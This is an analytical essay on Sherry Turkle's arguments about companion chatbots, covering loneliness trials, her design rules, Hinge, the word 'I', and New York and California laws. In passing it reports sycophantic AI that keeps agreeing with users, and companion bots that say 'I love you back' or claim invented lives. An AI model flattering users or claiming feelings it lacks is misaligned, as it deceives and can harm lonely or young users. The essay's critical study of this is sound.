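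The drop is small, about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and Ibrahim and colleagues had listed this measure as exploratory before they began. The result also supports only part of Turkle's explanation. The neutral AI had no more feeling for its users than the sycophantic one did, so constant agreement could explain the difference between the groups, but the absence of real feeling can't. Her complaint about missing friction therefore looks better supported than her complaint about missing feeling. A company that added friction to its AI might also struggle to sell it. When 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

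In a trial from November 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely and met more people in person. The effect on loneliness was about a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's scores vary), and it was still present two weeks after they could use AI again. Their mood and general well-being didn't change significantly.

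The participants knew which group they were in, and more people dropped out of the one-day group, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Most had used ChatGPT chiefly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Without it, some asked relatives for recipes or thought up ideas with colleagues. They had lost some human company even though they weren't seeking companionship from ChatGPT, and under Turkle's distinction between useful programs and artificial intimacy, most of their use would have counted as harmless.

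## What did she add in 2025, and what does she want done?

In the summer of 2024, Turkle mainly wanted companies to change what their chatbots say about themselves. She did not want to stop the programs, but she told Zomorodi on NPR's *Body Electric* (2024) that companies should remove lines such as "I love you back" and "I care about you", along with any claim to have lived a life. Zomorodi had encountered a mild example of this while testing the apps, when a bot named Barbara told her that it conducted interviews "for various purposes".

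The rest of Turkle's advice was for users, who she said should keep reminding themselves that an avatar is somewhere between a person and a fantasy, that it may "push buttons that may be destructive", and that they can leave. This is a lot to ask of a lonely person, and it is in tension with her own finding that people respond to almost any talking machine as a person. When Zomorodi asked whether the companies ever consulted her, Turkle said they didn't, but she still asked more of them in 2025.

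### Less pretence

On NPR's *Up First*, Turkle objected even to the word "relationship" for what people have with a chatbot. She wanted chatbots to say what they are, and designers to drop the friendly greetings and the pauses that imitate breathing. She approved of a chatbot that coaches people for job interviews, because it doesn't pretend to be anything else.

Zomorodi's own episode suggests that a bot's breathing matters. Her favourite of the bots she tried was "psychology bot", and her producer, Katie Monteleone, noticed that it breathed more than the others. Monteleone knew it wasn't real but realised that she had been thinking of it as human, even though it had introduced itself to Zomorodi as an artificial intelligence trained in counselling psychology. This is only one producer's reaction to one bot, but it supports Turkle's view that an honest introduction isn't enough if everything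 after it sounds like a person.

Her objection to the word "relationship" is less persuasive. In *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot*, an article on Sewell Setzer's death, Turkle and Pataranutaporn write that chatbots don't engage in relationships and "merely perform humanness". On her account, that is true of the chatbot. But the user's attachment is real, and her own term "artificial intimacy" is a name for it.

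### Three rules for designers

At Esther Perel's conference for therapists on 25 April 2025, Turkle proposed three rules for companion chatbots, which Barcay calls "rules of the road":

1. Companies should not market relational AI (programs that act as a friend or confidant) to children.
2. Designers should ask whether a product helps its users to grow inwardly.
3. Nobody should make products that pretend to be people.

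She had made all three points two weeks earlier, on 10 April, at a symposium on AI and human flourishing. MIT Media Lab's *AHA Symposium 2025* (2025) announced the event as the launch of a research programme on the subject, and Connect Speakers Bureau's *The Human Cost Of Talking To Machines* describes her talk.

Her bluntest rule was that "children should not be the consumers of relational AI." Adults like the married man learned to deal with other people long before they met a chatbot, but children are still learning, and Turkle thinks they learn from people who are unpredictable and sometimes disagree with them. Her 2026 book describes an eight-year-old in Chicago who phones his grandparents in China and talks to ChatGPT on the same phone. The essayist Jeannette Cooperman, who retells the story, says he sees his grandparents and ChatGPT as the same kind of thing. Turkle also reports that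 when children talk to her about a chatbot, they show "no curiosity about its nature", whereas the children she met in the early 1980s argued about whether a toy was alive. The boy's example is a good reason for caution, though today's children may simply find talking machines ordinary, as earlier children found the telephone.

This is also the rule with the best chance of becoming policy. At a public session in Davos in January 2026, Turkle called protecting children the "low-hanging fruit" for regulation, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum* (2026), and the other panellists agreed that children need special protection. She said that Mattel, OpenAI and Disney had slowed their releases of talking toys in response to concerns. But a rule about marketing wouldn't cover children's use of products that aren't sold to them as friends, such as when a 13-year-old opens a general-purpose chatbot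 for homework and ends up confiding in it.

The second rule is the most interesting and the hardest to use. Turkle's test is whether a product helps people develop "greater internal structure and resiliency" or only teaches them "to perform the behavior of doing better". It isn't clear how a company would find out. She complained at the symposium that AI research relies on measures of behaviour and overlooks people's inner lives, so a study showing that users sleep better or see more of their friends would presumably not satisfy her. Users can't settle it either, since someone who has only learned to act recovered might sincerely report being better. The test is useful as a question for designers to argue about, but a regulator couldn't enforce it.

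Turkle gives the example of grief technology. Some companies offer the bereaved an avatar of a dead relative to talk to. She described grieving as "bringing what we have lost, inside ourselves", and suggested that an avatar might keep people from ever saying goodbye. On this reading, a product fails if it spares users work they need to do themselves. Her complaint about machine-drafted love letters is similar. Whether mourners who use such an avatar do worse is still an empirical question, and a few conversations might help some of them say goodbye.

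She also warned the symposium against judging too early, saying that what happens "in the first three weeks" may not be the best guide to how a chatbot will change someone over time. That is a fair caution about the short randomised trials. But she didn't say how long would be long enough, so no result so far can test her prediction. If the harm takes years to build up, only a study lasting years could find it, and by then the chatbots in the study would be out of date.

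Her third rule, "Don't make products that pretend to be a person", widens her 2024 objection from particular sentences to the whole design. Her reason was that people respond emotionally to something that seems like a person, even when they know better and the chatbot admits it isn't real.

### Justin McLeod and AI at Hinge

McLeod, who shared the panel with her, was using AI at Hinge in two ways, which Barcay describes as a coach for writing profiles and, increasingly, a "proto-matchmaker". Both were meant to get people off the app and onto good dates in person. One feature, which Fortune (2025) calls "prompt feedback", helps users improve their answers to public prompts such as "my happy place". In June 2025 McLeod told Nolan (2025), in *Hinge’s CEO says dating isn’t something people should leave up to AI*, that he saw a future for AI as a coach or matchmaker but not as a stand-in for the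 person dating.

McLeod also criticized artificial companions. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, had said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15, and suggested that AI could become one of them. Fortune (2025) reported that McLeod compared this to eating fatty food. His interview with The Verge was titled *Hinge CEO Justin McLeod says dating AI chatbots is 'playing with fire'*.

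McLeod, the technologist on the panel, largely shared Turkle's view, and Barcay mentions no disagreement between them in a note on the discussion. McLeod's support is not strong evidence that she is right, because a dating app depends on people wanting to date each other, and artificial lovers compete with it.

They had more room to disagree about the profile coach. Turkle thinks that people find out what they feel by struggling to write it down, and writing a dating profile is a small exercise of that kind. In the coach's favour, prompt feedback responds to an answer the user has already written, which leaves the user more of the work than a machine's draft would. It would pass her second rule if users got better at describing themselves, but not if they only learned to write what the software rates highly. Many may not need it, since nearly half of the 1,000 dating-app users in a Bloomberg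 Intelligence study cited by Fortune said they had no trouble making a profile without AI. By December 2025, McLeod was working on Overtone, a new dating app that had started inside Hinge's parent company, Match Group.

### An interview coach, a therapy bot and a lover

The rules are easiest to judge when applied to particular products. The interview coach easily passes them. It doesn't claim to care whether the candidate gets the job, and a 17-year-old could use it without mistaking it for a friend. It might teach people to recite canned answers, which Turkle would call performing, but they soon face a human interviewer who can ask something unexpected, which tests what they learned sooner than most uses of a chatbot do.

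Whether a therapy bot meets the rules depends largely on its design. A program that guides someone through exercises after a job loss, of the kind Turkle accepted in 2024, can present itself as a set of exercises and break none of the rules. Psychology bot probably fails the third rule because, although it stated what it was, it simulated breathing and told its user that it was important "that you feel treated". On the second rule, Zomorodi said that her blood pressure dropped and her optimism grew, but Turkle would want to know whether she could cope better the next time without the bot.

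Neither rule accounts for the user's alternatives. Zomorodi told NPR listeners that people turn to these bots because they can't afford a therapist, live somewhere remote, or have a disability that keeps them at home.

A romantic companion breaks the third rule because the pretence is what the customer pays for. Without "I love you back" and the invented life, a company would have very little left to sell. Turkle says she isn't asking for a shutdown, but her third rule, applied consistently, would end this product in anything like its present form. Its defenders can answer that a pretence everyone has agreed to is fiction rather than fraud, and that adults are entitled to fiction. Turkle herself has said that many people enjoy pretend empathy while knowing what it is. Her best response is that a novel doesn't answer back, remember last week's conversation, or ask the reader to stay. That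 may justify stricter rules for companions than for novels, but it hardly shows that no adult should have a companion.

Turkle's rules also leave out privacy, so a companion could meet all of them and still pass on what people confess to it. Zomorodi reported that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had found an average of 2,600 trackers a minute in such apps, and that most of the companies say they can share users' information with the government or police without a court order.

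### Should anyone thank a chatbot?

The day before the panel, *The New York Times* published her remark that a chatbot "alive enough" for intimate conversations is alive enough for courtesy. This seems at odds with her advice nine months earlier to remember that "there is nobody home".

The two statements are consistent. In the version MIT News quotes, Turkle adds that the chatbot isn't really an important person in our lives, so the courtesy can't be for its benefit, but it could be for the user's. She believes people carry habits from machines over to each other, so someone who is curt all day with a machine that talks like a person might become curt with people. The remark also applies only to users who already confide in a chatbot, so it isn't a reason to thank one used as an interview coach.

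In practice, though, the two pieces of advice conflict. Thanking a program is one more way of treating it as a person, and Turkle wants people to practise the opposite. Her 2024 advice fits better with everything else she says, and the courtesy remark reads more like an observation about people who have already ignored that advice.

### The word "I"

By 2026 Turkle was objecting to chatbots' use of the word "I". Explaining the title of her book *Artificial Intimacy*, she said that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception", and called this "the original sin of artificial intimacy", according to Cooperman's essay. In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, a Harvard Gazette interview, she told Laine Perfas (2026) that there is no "I" there and that people are "biologically wired to respond" to the word. Two days later *Wired* published an interview with her by Steven Levy, which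 MIT News, the university's press office, lists as *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn’t Get to Say ‘I’ or ‘Me’*.

This position is stricter than the one she took on NPR in 2024, when a chatbot could have satisfied her by dropping declarations of love and false memories. An objection to "I" covers many more programs, including every assistant that says "I found three flights" and the interview coach she had praised, if the coach says "I would shorten that answer". Her opinion of artificial friends has hardened less, because she was already advising "a hard line" against them in December 2023, as the Harvard Gazette reported.

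Designers answer that people will anthropomorphise anyway. Cooperman admits that she has named every car she ever drove. Turkle replies that naming a car is "a projection of personhood onto the inanimate", whereas chatbots "demand to be treated as sentient and caring" and behave in ways that make people feel loved. The distinction is sound, because a car does nothing to encourage its owner to treat it as a person, while a company that writes a chatbot's lines is responsible for what they encourage.

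But her own earlier research gives the designers a better argument. Tamagotchis won their owners' affection without speaking, so a chatbot that remembers people's troubles and answers warmly will probably win it even without saying "I". Removing the word might weaken the effect a little, and researchers could easily test this by giving people otherwise identical chatbots with and without the first person. The pronoun also has honest uses. "I'm an AI" and "I may be wrong about this" are the kind of admission Turkle wants, and most people would find them clearer than sentences that avoid the word. Her 2024 demand is easier to defend, because hardly anyone is misled by "I found three flights", but "I love you back" makes a false claim about feelings.

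### What the law requires

Two American states now require part of what she asked for. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since 5 November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a notice that the chatbot isn't human wherever a reasonable person might think it was. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also give a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those users. Both laws require a procedure for handling talk of suicide.

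These laws require chatbots to say what they are, as Turkle asked. That was probably the least important of her requests, since on her account a notice every three hours shouldn't change much. Neither law stops a companion from telling an adult that it loves them, and California's limits what companies may do with companions for children but doesn't ban such companions. Turkle and Pataranutaporn had anticipated this kind of response, calling guardrails, age requirements and parental sign-offs "worthy conversations" that distract from the more important point that artificial intimacy is no substitute for human connection. But no legislature can enact that point, and her rule about children would need something very like an age requirement to work.

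More laws may follow. Writing in August for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose argues that many of them copy measures that failed with social media, such as age verification and blanket bans, and recommends parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead, so that children don't lose tools that help them. Turkle would have to reply that the harm she fears won't be documented until the children have grown up. That is a reasonable argument for caution about an eight-year-old's talking toy, but a much weaker one for keeping a 17-year-old away from chatbots altogether.

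China has gone further and restricted AI companions. A therapist interviewed for TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* warned that banning them could make loneliness worse. This is the users' strongest case against Turkle, because it doesn't depend on the machine caring about anyone. Users may already know that it doesn't care and still have no one else to talk to.

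In 2024 she called the shortage of therapists a profound question but didn't answer it. By October 2026 she had an answer. She told Laine Perfas that the shortage is a political choice, made by a country that cuts money for therapy and social work while it builds data centres. She also said that the technology industry worsens such problems and then offers itself as the only solution. Paying for more human help would answer the users' objection better than any rule about pronouns. But it would take years, and she doesn't say what someone on a waiting list should do until then.
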